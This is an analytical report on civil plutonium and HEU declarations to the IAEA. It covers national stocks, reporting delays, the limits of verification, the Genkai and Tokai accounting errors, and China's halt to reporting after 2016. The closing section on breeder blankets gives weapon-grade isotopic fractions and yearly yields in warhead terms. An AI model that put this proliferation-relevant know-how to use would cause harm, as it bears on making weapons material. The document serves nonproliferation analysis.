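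Much of the French increase is in line 3 of Annex B, which covers plutonium in fresh MOX fuel and other finished products. France declared 5.0 tonnes on this line for 1996, 22.1 for 2007 and 39.1 for 2023. Turning plutonium into fuel or other products therefore does not guarantee that a reactor will soon use it. The form does not separate fuel awaiting a reactor from other finished products, so readers cannot tell from the figures how much of the 39.1 tonnes anyone plans to load.

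Russia's stock has risen more steadily, by a little over a tonne a year on average. Most of it is in stores at reprocessing plants, which held 27.2 tonnes in 1996 and 56.7 tonnes in 2017. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* notes that Russia has slowed this growth by using some civil plutonium as fuel for its breeder reactors.

### Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Japan

Germany's stock rose from 4.9 tonnes in 1996 to 12.5 tonnes in 2003. By 2005 all of it was in finished products, and within two years it had halved, probably because power companies loaded their MOX fuel into reactors. Once a reactor has run on this fuel, the plutonium left in the fuel is declared as plutonium in spent fuel, under Annex C instead of Annex B. Germany still declared 0.5 tonnes for the end of 2016 and zero for the end of 2017. According to IPFM's summary for 2024, that year was only the fifth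 in a row in which Germany had no separated plutonium. This is inconsistent with the zero for 2017 unless Germany held a small amount again in between.

Germany's declared zero also covers only German territory. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in 2010 that the German and Swiss governments did not seem to know how much unirradiated plutonium their electricity companies held abroad. It attributed the gap in Germany's knowledge to the lack of central accounts and did not suspect the government of hiding the figure.

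Most of Belgium's declared plutonium was in the course of manufacture, a category that fell from 1.7 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2007. The 1.4 tonnes that remained in finished products in 2007 all belonged to foreign owners, and that plutonium has since gone too.

In 2016 Switzerland shipped about 20 kg of plutonium to the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex that takes in small foreign stocks to keep them secure. Its declared stock fell from "less than 50 kg" to "less than 2 kg" that year. Belgium, Germany and Japan have also sent plutonium there, according to a 2026 post on the panel's website. Such shipments reduce the sender's figure without using up any plutonium. The American operator announced only in 2026 that it had finished mixing the Swiss material with an additive that makes the plutonium hard to recover.

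The amount of plutonium Japan owned more than doubled, from about 20 tonnes in 1996 to 43 tonnes in 2004, but the amount held in Japan rose by only about half a tonne. The rest of the increase accumulated in storage in Britain and France as plants there reprocessed Japanese fuel. Japan's total reached 47.8 tonnes in 2016 and has since fallen to 44.4 tonnes.

According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry association, the total stayed the same in 2025 because the foreign plants recovered no more Japanese plutonium and no Japanese power station loaded new MOX fuel. Fuel shipped from France that year for two reactors at Takahama raised the stock in Japan to 9.9 tonnes.

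Japan has published figures for the end of 2025, but the panel's latest comparison of the reporting countries covers 2024.

### Growth and the aim of balance

Declared civil stocks passed 250 tonnes at the end of 2007, even without the American figures. Berkhout had projected that level for 2010. The IAEA had expected in the 1990s that the world's civil stock would settle at around 130 tonnes, which it never did.

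Germany, Belgium and Switzerland have come closest to balancing supply and demand, and have almost no unirradiated plutonium left at home. Japan has stopped adding to its total, but can reduce it only by loading MOX fuel faster than it separates plutonium.

Britain's level stock is a poor example of balance, because the country has no new supply and no demand. Its 137 tonnes in product stores are hard to call a "reasonable working stock" when it has no reactors to use them. In France and Russia, supply still exceeds use. During 2024 the French stock grew by 3.0 tonnes and the Russian stock by 1.2. These two increases account for most of the 5-tonne rise in IPFM's comparison. Part of the remainder may reflect rounding, because the United States gave its total as 49 tonnes for 2023 and 49.4 for 2024.

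The guidelines are so loosely worded that none of this clearly puts a government in breach of them. But 28 years of declarations show little sign that their aim has influenced the countries with the largest reprocessing programmes. Britain stopped separating plutonium without any agreement on limits, and French stocks have grown faster than before despite the guidelines.

### The American stock

The American figure has little to do with civil nuclear power. The plutonium in MOX fuel and other finished products has stayed at about 4.6 tonnes since the first declaration. Most of the other 44.8 tonnes, listed as "held elsewhere", is probably surplus weapons material. The United States declares such material as soon as it is designated as surplus.

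American declarations change with decisions about weapons. The "held elsewhere" line rose from 40.3 tonnes in 2006 to 49.3 in 2007. The United States does not reprocess civil fuel, so the increase almost certainly came from designating more military plutonium as surplus. The Institute for Science and International Security left the American stock out of its chart of the nine states' totals because it could not easily separate the civil part from the military part.

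Disposal probably explains most of the later fall from 53.9 to 49.4 tonnes. The United States also reports plutonium that it has disposed of as waste, which had reached 4.7 tonnes by 2022 and 5.3 tonnes by 2024. The declared stock in 2024 was no smaller than in 2017, so either the extra waste came from plutonium outside the declared total, or the government had added other plutonium to the stock.

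Even with this American material, the declarations leave out about a third of the world's separated plutonium. IPFM estimates that the world had about 570 tonnes at the beginning of 2025. The undeclared plutonium includes about 140 tonnes that were in weapons or available for them. Most of the rest is in Russia and India. Russia has two stocks, together about 40 tonnes, that came from its weapons programme and that it had promised not to use in weapons. India, which does not take part in the guidelines, has about 10 tonnes.

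### Decisions that may change later figures

The United States planned to dilute its surplus plutonium and bury it as waste until an executive order ended that programme in May 2025. The government set up another programme to offer the plutonium to industry. In October the Department of Energy invited proposals for 19.7 tonnes, and in 2026 it reported negotiations with five companies: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. The companies are exploring whether the plutonium could be used as fuel for advanced reactors or in research on them.

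The offered amount equals about 40 percent of the American declaration. If a company makes fuel from it, the plutonium should first move from "held elsewhere" to the lines for manufacture and finished products. The American total would fall only when a reactor irradiated the fuel, so even a successful programme might not change the total for some years.

Russia's change of policy concerns plutonium it has never declared under the guidelines. In the 2010 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement with the United States, it pledged not to use 25 tonnes of weapons plutonium for military purposes, and planned to burn it in breeder reactors. It suspended the work in 2016 and formally left the agreement in October 2025. Russia reports former military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful use, so the exit closes the main route by which the 25 tonnes would have entered its declarations.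 The exit will not reduce the 66.1 tonnes in its latest declaration.

France shows how easily military plutonium can stay outside the declarations. It reduced its arsenal in the 1990s and now says explicitly that it will use the plutonium this released to make new weapons if necessary.

Britain has made the decision that could reduce the declared total most. On 24 January 2025, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) announced that the government would immobilise the British-owned plutonium stored at Sellafield in Cumbria. The government wants to put the plutonium "beyond reach" by locking it into a solid form suitable for deep underground disposal.

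In 2011 the British government preferred to turn the plutonium into MOX fuel but left other options open, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025). Britain's MOX plant closed that year, however. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said in *Plutonium* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, that no British reactor project uses plutonium fuel.

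The UK government is studying two methods for disposing of its civil plutonium. One makes ceramic pellets, known as disposal MOX, which resemble reactor fuel but are designed for burial. The other uses high pressure and temperature to turn the plutonium into a rock-like ceramic. Ministers have not yet approved either method for the main stock.

The UK has barely begun to dispose of its civil plutonium. In August 2025 the government allocated £154 million to the work, and by December Sellafield had converted one can of plutonium residue into a stable waste form, out of about 400 cans due for treatment (IPFM's *A step toward the disposition of UK civilian plutonium* (2025)).

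Britain's decision to immobilise plutonium covers only the plutonium it owns, so the 21.7 tonnes belonging to Japan would stay in the British declaration until the two governments settled what to do with them. Britain might also have to keep declaring its own plutonium after immobilising it, because on a plain reading of Annex B an unirradiated ceramic pellet is still a finished product that contains plutonium. It could stop once the IAEA ended safeguards on the material, because the guidelines would then no longer apply.

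### Late and missing reports

Most governments declare their year-end plutonium holdings seven to ten months later, according to the dates on the IAEA's web page of declarations, *Communication Received from Certain Member States*. From 2017 to 2025, Japan sent its figures between late July and late September each year. The United States, when it is on time, sends them in September or October. Belgium now usually takes four or five months, and Switzerland, which has almost no plutonium to declare, once took a week.

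The long delays are spread across the whole period. The US mission sent the American figures for the end of 1999 in September 2001. The United States and Russia did not send their figures for the end of 2012 until the spring of 2014. Belgium has sent two years' figures together four times, the last in 2014, when it also corrected the figures for a third year.

The Institute for Science and International Security wrote in 2010 that governments regularly submitted their declarations promptly. The US record has since worsened, with the declarations for 2019 and 2023 missing. IPFM at first reused the US figures for 2022 to calculate a world total for 2023. This introduced little error because the US stock changes slowly, but the same method would understate a stock that was growing quickly.

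A declaration can be missing from the IAEA's list because the agency has not yet published it, rather than because the government is late. On 7 March 2025, IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* reported that Britain had not yet sent the agency its figures for the end of 2023, although the Office for Nuclear Regulation had already published them on its website. IPFM later corrected the entry. Britain had sent the declaration in September 2024, but the IAEA did not publish it until 11 June 2025. By contrast, the agency had published Switzerland's declaration for the same year five days after the date of the Swiss note.

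Domestic publication therefore let readers see the British figures at least three months before the IAEA released them. Britain had also published its figures for 2017 at home first. But domestic publication is not always quick. When a member of Parliament asked on 17 November 2025 how large the stock was, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium* (2025) still gave the quantity at the end of 2023 and described those figures as the most recent available.

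### Highly enriched uranium

Britain, France and Germany have added their civil highly enriched uranium (HEU) to their declarations since the mid-2000s. The IAEA circulated Britain's first HEU statement in September 2004, France's that December and Germany's in February 2005.

France has the largest of the three stocks, with 5,363 kg at the end of 2024. About 70 percent of it was unirradiated, mostly at research facilities. The stock grew by 384 kg in 2017. IPFM thinks the increase was probably Russian-supplied uranium that a French company was holding to make fuel for a German research reactor. The declaration cannot confirm this because France reports how much of its plutonium is foreign-owned but does not do the same for its uranium.

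Germany reported about 1.4 tonnes for the same date. Two thirds of it was in spent research reactor fuel, and that amount has not changed since 2017.

The British stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) roughly halved, from 1,241 kg in 2017 to 637 kg in 2024. Unirradiated HEU at places such as laboratories and research centres fell from 772 to 63 kg, while the quantity at fuel factories rose from 329 to 438 kg, so some of the uranium may only have moved within the country.

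The three governments together declared about 7.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for the end of 2024, including irradiated material. IPFM estimates the world's unirradiated HEU alone at about 1,240 tonnes, with about 1,100 tonnes of that in weapons or available for weapons programmes. Russia and the United States, which hold most of the military stock, do not include HEU figures in their plutonium declarations.

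## Who checks the figures

No outside body is responsible for checking the plutonium declarations. Each total starts as measurements in plants and stores, then passes through several offices before the IAEA circulates it. Somebody could notice a mistake at each stage. Safeguards inspectors are the outsiders best placed to notice one, but they must keep what they learn confidential.

### From the plant to the IAEA circular

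The plant's operator produces the original numbers. In a reprocessing plant, staff measure how much plutonium solution is in each tank and analyse samples to find the plutonium concentration. At later stages, staff weigh oxide powder and count finished fuel assemblies. A badly calibrated instrument or an unrepresentative sample makes the figure wrong from the start. The operator may discover the error when it takes its physical inventory, and inspectors may also find it if the plant is under safeguards. Under Britain's safeguards agreement with the IAEA (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2024), the agency makes "independent measurements and observations" at the plants it selects, as well as reading the accounts.

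The operator reports to a national authority, which combines the accounts of all the plants. In Britain this is the Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* explains that regulations made in 2019 place duties on every holder of civil nuclear material in the country. A national authority depends on the plants' measurements, but it can compare their accounts and catch errors that a single operator would miss, such as one plant recording a shipment of 100 kg and another recording the arrival of 98 kg.

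Some governments then publish figures at home. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Situation of Separated Plutonium Management in Japan* (2013) lists the holdings of individual plants in kilograms, with the previous year's figures in brackets, and ends with the totals for the IAEA. Anyone can check these figures for errors. Where a government publishes no such report, outsiders see only the rounded totals.

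The government then copies the totals onto the Annex B form and sends it to the IAEA under a diplomatic note. An official could enter a number on the wrong line, and only someone who also had the national accounts could detect the error.

The IAEA adds a cover page and publishes the note. For some countries, above all Japan, it also holds safeguards accounts of the same plutonium, so its staff could compare the two. The guidelines do not call for this comparison, and confidentiality would limit what staff could say about it. Under the British agreement, the agency may share what it learns from safeguards only with its Board of Governors and staff who need to know. It may publish summary figures only if the Board decides to and Britain agrees. The agency therefore does not endorse the declarations it publishes in its circulars, even if its inspectors have measured the plutonium.

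### Safeguards on the declared stock

Safeguards apply to the plutonium itself, not to the declared figures. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), about 146 of the 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024 are under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. The other 232 tonnes are not, although governments have made various commitments not to use this plutonium for military purposes. The panel does not break these totals down by state, but the breakdown below adds up to them.

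| Tonnes of unirradiated plutonium, end of 2024 | Under safeguards | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| In France, French-owned | 99.25 | |
| In France, foreign-owned | 14.45 | |
| In the United Kingdom, British-owned | | 116.8 |
| In the United Kingdom, foreign-owned | 24.1 | |
| In Japan | 8.6 | |
| In Russia | | 66.1 |
| In the United States | | 49.4 |
| Total | 146.4 | 232.3 |

Japan's 8.6 tonnes of plutonium are under IAEA safeguards because the NPT requires it. French-owned plutonium is under Euratom safeguards. Friess, Kütt and colleagues report in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that Russia offers none of the plutonium it declares as civilian for IAEA safeguards.

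The United States has placed about 3 tonnes of surplus plutonium, stored at the Savannah River Site, under IAEA safeguards. IPFM counts this plutonium as safeguarded in its global estimate, but its total of 232 tonnes outside safeguards is correct only if the same plutonium is included there. Counting it as safeguarded throughout gives about 149 tonnes under safeguards and 229 outside.

The safeguarded column also includes both strongly and weakly protected plutonium. Japan may not take plutonium out of safeguards to make weapons, whereas a nuclear-weapon state can withdraw its own material. The IAEA's conclusions are accordingly narrower for nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, its conclusion about the five of them covered only "nuclear material in selected facilities" where it had applied safeguards, not the rest of their civil material.

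### British plutonium after Euratom

The largest doubtful entry in the table is the 116.8 tonnes of British-owned plutonium, all of which Friess and colleagues list as unsafeguarded. Euratom safeguarded all civil plutonium in Britain until the end of 2020. The Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards* reports that a new voluntary-offer agreement between Britain and the IAEA came into force on 31 December, replacing one that had included Euratom.

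The IAEA safeguards some of the plutonium stores in Britain. Its annual report for 2023 lists two stores at Sellafield, the Thorp Product Store and SNM Store 9, among the facilities that were under its safeguards or held safeguarded material. IAEA inspections at Sellafield predate the new agreement. According to a UK government factsheet written before Britain left Euratom, the IAEA was already inspecting parts of the site that held separated plutonium. Britain lost Euratom's coverage of everything else when it left.

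The Office for Nuclear Regulation says on its web page *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that it sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility that Britain offers. The IAEA therefore has figures for the civil facilities it has not selected for inspection, but it does not routinely verify those figures.

The IAEA does not publish how much plutonium it safeguards in each nuclear-weapon state, but its combined total limits how much there can be in any one of them. At the end of 2023 it had 10,892 significant quantities of separated plutonium, or about 87 tonnes, under voluntary-offer agreements. About 3 tonnes of this was American. The only facilities the agency listed under safeguards in China were a power reactor and an enrichment plant, and the only one in Russia was a store belonging to a uranium enrichment centre, so nearly all of the remaining 84 tonnes must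 have been in France and Britain. Britain held 140.9 tonnes at the time, so at least 57 tonnes there were outside IAEA safeguards. The actual amount was certainly higher, because the agency also lists the reprocessing plant at La Hague and the Melox fuel factory, so some of the 84 tonnes was in France.

IPFM counts foreign-owned plutonium at Sellafield as safeguarded and British-owned plutonium as not, although safeguards apply to buildings and the material in them, whoever the owner is. The distinction has some legal basis. In 1983 the British government told Parliament that it could not withdraw material from safeguards if a supplier country had restricted that material to civil use (Hansard (1983)). Under the present agreement, Britain may withdraw plutonium that is free of such foreign conditions for reasons of national security, after giving the IAEA advance notice. In the same parliamentary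 answer, the government said that the earlier agreement, which had a similar clause, "was not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defence use.

British-owned plutonium is best counted separately, because Britain has offered it for safeguards and the IAEA inspects an undisclosed part of it. If the agency's 84 tonnes included all 24.1 tonnes of foreign-owned plutonium in Britain, it could include at most 60 tonnes of British-owned plutonium. The declared stock outside safeguards would then be between about 170 and 229 tonnes. The lower figure assumes that the IAEA safeguards no plutonium in France, so the true figure must be higher.

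Outsiders also do not know how intensively the IAEA inspects. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency does not publish the number of inspections it carries out in the nuclear-weapon states.

### Comparing the published figures

Readers without access to the plants can check the declarations against each other, for example by comparing what a country says it owns abroad with what the host countries say they hold for foreigners. At the end of 2024, Japan reported 21.713 tonnes in Britain and 14.079 tonnes in France. Britain declared 24.1 tonnes of foreign-owned plutonium and France 14.45 tonnes, so each total is large enough to include the plutonium Japan reported in that country.

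Subtracting Japan's share and Italy's 1.58 tonnes leaves about 0.8 tonnes in Britain and just under 0.4 in France that belonged to others. These remainders are also plausible. They may include Germany's undeclared plutonium abroad, and Friess and colleagues mention very small stocks belonging to the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

This comparison would reveal a host country that had left out a large foreign stock, or an owner that claimed more than its hosts held, but it is much less likely to reveal smaller errors. Japan could overstate its plutonium in Britain by 0.8 tonnes, or about 100 significant quantities, without contradicting the British total, because the form does not list the foreign owners. The two figures also may not be independent. Japan's figure presumably comes from the companies that store the material, in which case agreement shows only that both governments used the same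 accounts.

This comparison is impossible for countries that leave the ownership notes of Annex B blank. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Switzerland left them blank for 1996. Switzerland did report 6 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel it had sent abroad for reprocessing, but said the plutonium might still be in the fuel or might already have been separated, so nobody could match it with a line in the British or French declaration.

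Readers can also compare one year with the next and see whether known events explain the change. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014) did this for the figures at the end of 2013. Japan's plutonium in Britain had risen by 2,950 kg in a year. In April 2013, Japan took ownership of 650 kg of German plutonium there in a swap. The Japan Times (2014) reported that 2.3 tonnes of the increase came from reprocessing in Britain, which accounts for the rest.

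Japan's plutonium in France fell by 1,585 kg over the same year. A shipment of fuel to the Takahama-3 reactor accounts for 901 kg of the drop. The word "swap" suggests that Germany received 650 kg of Japanese plutonium in France in return for its own plutonium in Britain. If so, 34 kg is left over, which radioactive decay could explain.

Such a comparison reveals sudden changes and arithmetic errors. It will not reveal plutonium that a government has left out every year, because the omission does not affect the change from one year to the next. It also requires figures in kilograms, because the rounding in Annex B would hide a difference as small as 34 kg.

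A third check follows the plutonium from the reprocessing plant to the reactor. The stock at the end of a period should equal the stock at the beginning, plus any plutonium separated or imported, minus any irradiated in reactors, exported, or lost to waste and decay. If the declared stock is smaller than this, some plutonium is missing from the account. The calculation requires figures for shipments and fuel loading that countries are not expected to declare under the guidelines, but Japan publishes enough to make it possible.

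### The fuel left out at Genkai

The best-documented error in the declarations concerns 640 kg of plutonium in Japan, or 80 significant quantities. The plutonium was in fresh MOX fuel, which the operator loaded into the Genkai-3 reactor between about 9 and 12 March 2011. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March, and Genkai-3 did not start up with the new fuel. The operator removed the fuel, still unirradiated, in March 2013.

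Japan left this plutonium out of its declarations for the end of 2011 and 2012, which it submitted in 2012 and 2013. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014), the fuel did not appear in any category of the national report or the declaration. Masafumi Takubo, a member of the panel, noticed the omission and reported it on Kakujoho, a nuclear information website. The story reached the newspapers in June 2014, almost two and a half years after the date of the first wrong figure.

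An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission said the 640 kg of unreported fuel was exempt because it was inside a reactor, and the commission regarded any such fuel as "being used", even though the reactor was offline (The Japan Times' *Japan failed to report 640 kg of nuclear fuel to IAEA* (2014)). Experts quoted in the same article called the failure to report it an "inappropriate omission".

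The wording of the guidelines supports the experts. Line 3 of Annex B covers plutonium in unirradiated MOX fuel "at reactor sites or elsewhere", with no exception for fuel that an operator has loaded but not yet used. Until the reactor runs, a chemist could separate the plutonium from loaded fuel as easily as from fuel in a storage rack. Japan could fairly say that removing fuel from a closed reactor is slow and conspicuous, but the form does not cover how accessible the plutonium is.

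Readers comparing one year with the next had little warning. Japan declared 1.6 tonnes of plutonium in finished fuel for the end of 2011, about 0.6 tonnes less than a year earlier. They would naturally have assumed that a reactor had burned the difference.

Tracking the fuel from delivery to use does reveal the error. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *MOX fuel in Japan* (2014) calculated that Japan had received 4,390 kg of plutonium in MOX fuel from 1999 to 2013, excluding a shipment it sent back. Reactors had irradiated 1,888 kg of this, so about 2,501 kg should have remained in fresh fuel at the reactor sites. Japan had reported 959 kg at power stations for the end of 2012, and the Takahama shipment added 901 kg in 2013, giving a total of 1,860 kg, about 640 kg too little.

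The missing plutonium reappeared in the figures in September 2014, when the Japan Atomic Energy Commission published its report for the end of 2013. The stock in Japan had grown by 1,538 kg: 901 kg from the Takahama shipment and 640 kg from Genkai, less 3 kg of processing losses. In the declaration to the IAEA, plutonium in unirradiated MOX fuel rose from 1.6 to 3.1 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan submitted its 2013 plutonium report to IAEA* (2014).

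The return of the 640 kg to Japan's declared total does not prove that Japan had conceded the point, although the panel describes it as the correction of an error. The fuel was no longer in the reactor at the end of 2013, so Japan would have counted it under its own rule. The panel's summary also still gives 1.6 tonnes for 2012, the figure without the Genkai fuel. Japan's form now explicitly includes fuel that an operator has loaded but not used, which is clearer evidence of a change.

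The omitted plutonium made up about 6 percent of all plutonium in Japan at the end of 2012, and almost 30 percent of what Japan should have declared in finished fuel. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards throughout, as is all of Japan's nuclear material, so the agency had its own information about the fuel but still circulated the incomplete figures two years in a row.

### The shortfall at Tokai

The Genkai fuel was missing from the accounts because of a decision about what to count, but plutonium can also be missing because nobody knows exactly how much there is. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003)). The plant had extracted about 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was roughly 3 percent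 of the expected amount, or more than 25 significant quantities.

The expected amount was an estimate, as figures for plutonium in spent fuel always are. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reported that in April the science ministry reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. The ministry had traced 106 kg to highly radioactive liquid waste, some of which the plant had since turned into glass. Another 29 kg had decayed in storage, and 12 kg had probably stuck to the metal tubes that held the fuel, which the plant had thrown away separately.

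The ministry ruled out theft, and the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. Besides the operator's word, the agency also had its own measurements. In 1996 it had agreed with Japan to take random samples of the liquid waste, and the results differed from what the operator had declared. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA gave the results to the Japanese authorities in 1998, about five years before the government announced the shortfall.

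The remaining 59 kg is a little over seven significant quantities. Spread over 25 years, it comes to less than 2.5 kg a year, which measurement errors could easily produce. An innocent explanation is therefore likely but not confirmed, because small thefts over many years could produce the same total.

Japan's declarations may still have been correct despite the shortfall, because Annex B covers plutonium after separation and most of the 206 kg seems never to have reached the product store. The episode shows how imprecise a comparison between the plutonium in spent fuel and the plutonium in store can be. A reader who found a 3 percent gap between the two could not tell whether the missing plutonium was in the waste or had been taken.

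Fuel factories have a similar difficulty. In May 1994 Japanese officials acknowledged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust in 17 glove boxes at Tokai's MOX fuel plant. Glove boxes are the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the powder. According to WISE (1994), an anti-nuclear information service, a spokesman for the operator said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." The plutonium was still in the building, but the operator could not measure it properly while it was in the equipment.

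The same percentage error in measurement amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that Tokai separated only 259 kg in 2004, while the planned tests at the much bigger Rokkasho plant would separate about 3.5 tonnes. A 1 percent measurement error would be 2.6 kg at Tokai, a third of a significant quantity, and 35 kg at Rokkasho, more than four significant quantities. The group adds that yearly differences too small to cause alarm can add up to more than a significant quantity over several years.

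### What an unverified figure is worth

None of these comparisons would reveal plutonium that a government deliberately left out of its declaration, because they all start from what governments have disclosed. If a secret plant separated plutonium from undeclared fuel, the material would be missing from both sides of the calculation, and the figures would still balance. Inspectors look for undeclared activities in countries such as Japan, but in the nuclear-weapon states the IAEA's conclusions cover only the selected facilities. Outsiders need other evidence, such as the satellite images that analysts use to estimate China's production.

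The Genkai case is good evidence that the declarations have some value. Takubo could show that Japan was wrong because Japan had published a figure, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission then had to defend its method in public. A government that publishes a false figure risks having it contradicted by a later shipment, inspection or change of policy, and the risk grows each year because each new figure has to be consistent with the last.

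But Genkai was a favourable case for outside checking, and the error still lasted through two rounds of declarations. Japan publishes its holdings by plant and in kilograms, and the fuel had arrived in shipments that outsiders could count. Japan also had no apparent intention to deceive, and everybody knew that the omitted fuel existed.

An inaccurate declaration is most likely to be contradicted if it comes from a country that already accepts full safeguards and publishes detailed accounts, but these countries give other governments the least reason to worry. Russia's figures are much less likely to be contradicted. A reader can check whether its 66.1 tonnes is consistent with the 64.9 tonnes of the year before, but no international inspector measures the plutonium behind either number.

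## China's declarations and their end after 2016

China has stopped publishing its civil plutonium figures, while Russia still publishes its own every year. China's first declaration, which the IAEA circulated in *Communications reçues de certains Etats membres* (1998), gave figures for the end of 1996, and its last gave figures for the end of 2016.

For most of those years China had no separated civil plutonium to report. According to IPFM's *Countries*, it declared its first 13.8 kg for the end of 2010, and the stock had grown to 40.9 kg, about five significant quantities, by the end of 2016. If China had reported only "less than 50 kg" in both years, readers could not have seen that the stock had tripled.

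In its last note, on 18 September 2017, China's mission in Vienna told the IAEA that it was sending the figures "in accordance with China's commitment under the Guidelines" and gave no sign that China was about to stop. It had sent the previous year's figures on 28 August 2016, so other governments could expect the next set in the late summer of 2018.

In December 2019 the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) wrote that China had "not yet submitted" its figures for 2017, which suggested that they were only late. By 2 March 2026 the panel counted eight missing years, from 2017 to 2024. Its estimate of world stocks later that year also gave 2016 as the last year for which China had reported. Some sources date the end of reporting to 2017, when China sent its last letter, and others to 2018, when it first failed to send one.

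### What China was building

China's civil reprocessing programme grew out of its military one. According to *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi 2025), Li Peng, then vice premier, announced a plan in 1987 to end military reprocessing at Plant 404, a complex in Gansu province, and to build a civil plant. The civil pilot plant, on the same site, started up in about 2010, which fits the date of the first 13.8 kg, but a series of defects apparently kept it from full operation until about 2019. China therefore stopped declaring its plutonium shortly before it could produce much.

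After 2015, construction began on the first of two larger demonstration plants in the desert nearby. Builders had finished the civil engineering by February 2020, and Kobayashi expected the plant to start in 2025 or 2026. Work on the second began around 2020, and he does not expect it to operate before 2030. Gansu's 2021 investment plan set aside 300 billion yuan for reprocessing facilities, including these two. Neither the Chinese government nor the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that runs the sites, has published details of the plants, so analysts use satellite images to date the work.

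China intends to use the separated plutonium as fuel for fast breeder reactors. It has built two, both CFR-600s, at Xiapu in Fujian province. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, reports that by November 2024 China had also completed a factory at Jinta in Gansu that can make 20 tonnes of MOX fuel a year. The table lists these projects alongside the declarations.

| Year | Declarations | Plants and reactors |
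|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13.8 kg at the end of the year | Pilot reprocessing plant starts up |
| 2016 | 40.9 kg at the end of the year | First demonstration reprocessing plant at an early stage |
| 2017 | Last declaration sent | Construction of the first CFR-600 begins |
| 2018 | First declaration missed | Russia agrees to supply CFR-600 fuel |
| 2019 | None | Pilot plant probably reaches full operation |
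| 2020 | None | Construction of the second CFR-600 begins |
| 2023 | None | First CFR-600 begins trial operation |
| 2024 | None | MOX factory complete by November |
| 2026 | None for 2017–2024 as of March | Second CFR-600 probably begins trial operation |

Outsiders disagree about how well the first breeder works. Zhang cites Chinese sources who say it joined the grid in early 2024 and passed a one-week test at full power. Kobayashi watched the cooling water it discharges into the sea. The flow began in the summer of 2023 but stopped at times, and in November 2025 he judged that the reactor had not yet reached full operation. Both accounts could be right, since a reactor can run at full power for a week and still break down often.

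Chinese sources told Zhang that the second reactor probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, but the government has announced nothing. Thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with this but do not confirm it, because the two reactors share a cooling-water outlet.

So far the breeders appear to run on uranium. Russia supplied the first CFR-600 with HEU, and an industry source told Zhang that the second uses it too. The much smaller China Experimental Fast Reactor has also used HEU. Chinese scientists said as late as 2013 that it would switch to MOX fuel after a trial period, but the Carnegie Endowment (2017) read a new Russian fuel contract as a sign that it would stay on HEU indefinitely.

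China may therefore be separating plutonium faster than it can use it, which governments should avoid under the guidelines. If China still reported its civil plutonium, the figure would probably be rising, even if the Jinta factory had turned some of the plutonium into fresh fuel.

### How a breeder makes weapon-grade plutonium

In an ordinary power reactor, water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons readily turn plutonium-239 into the unwanted plutonium-240. A breeder reactor does not slow its neutrons. A study group of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, compared the probability that a neutron makes plutonium-239 with the probability that it makes plutonium-240. The ratio of the first to the second is about 200 times higher for fast neutrons than for the slow ones in an ordinary reactor.

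Operators can surround a breeder reactor's core with a "blanket" of uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons escaping from the core and turns into plutonium-239. Reprocessing the blanket separately from the core fuel yields plutonium with a higher share of plutonium-239 than the about 93 percent that weapon designers usually ask for.

The study group takes its figures from a physics paper on the BN-800, a Russian breeder. After 420 days, plutonium-239 would make up 96.5 percent of the plutonium in the blanket above and below the core and 97.5 percent of that in the blanket around it. If the reactor ran 80 percent of the time, the blankets would yield 162 kg of plutonium a year. The study group assumes that a modern warhead needs about 4 kg, so this would be enough for 40 warheads.

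A CFR-600 has about three quarters of the BN-800's electrical output. If its blankets yielded plutonium in proportion, each reactor would make about 120 kg a year, enough for 30 warheads. Ford and Thomas Countryman wrote in *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* (2021) that the two breeders could give China 1,440 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, which would take about six years of steady running at 240 kg a year for the pair.

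These figures describe what the reactors could produce. Satellite images show the buildings and the cooling water but not whether the operators have loaded a uranium blanket. A declaration would not show this either, because Annex B does not include isotopic composition.

### The condition on Russian fuel

Countries that export nuclear fuel usually require the buyer to use the fuel, and any plutonium that forms in it, only for peaceful purposes. If the condition covered only the fuel, a buyer could run it in a reactor and make weapons from the plutonium without breaking its promise. Russia agreed in 2018 to supply fuel for the CFR-600's whole working life, and in January 2019 the Russian company TVEL signed a contract for the first seven years. Zhang notes that because the reactors use Russian fuel and technology, China may not use the material they produce for military purposes.

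Kobayashi also cites China's 1988 safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in which China declared that it would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. Diverting plutonium from the breeders would probably violate that declaration too.

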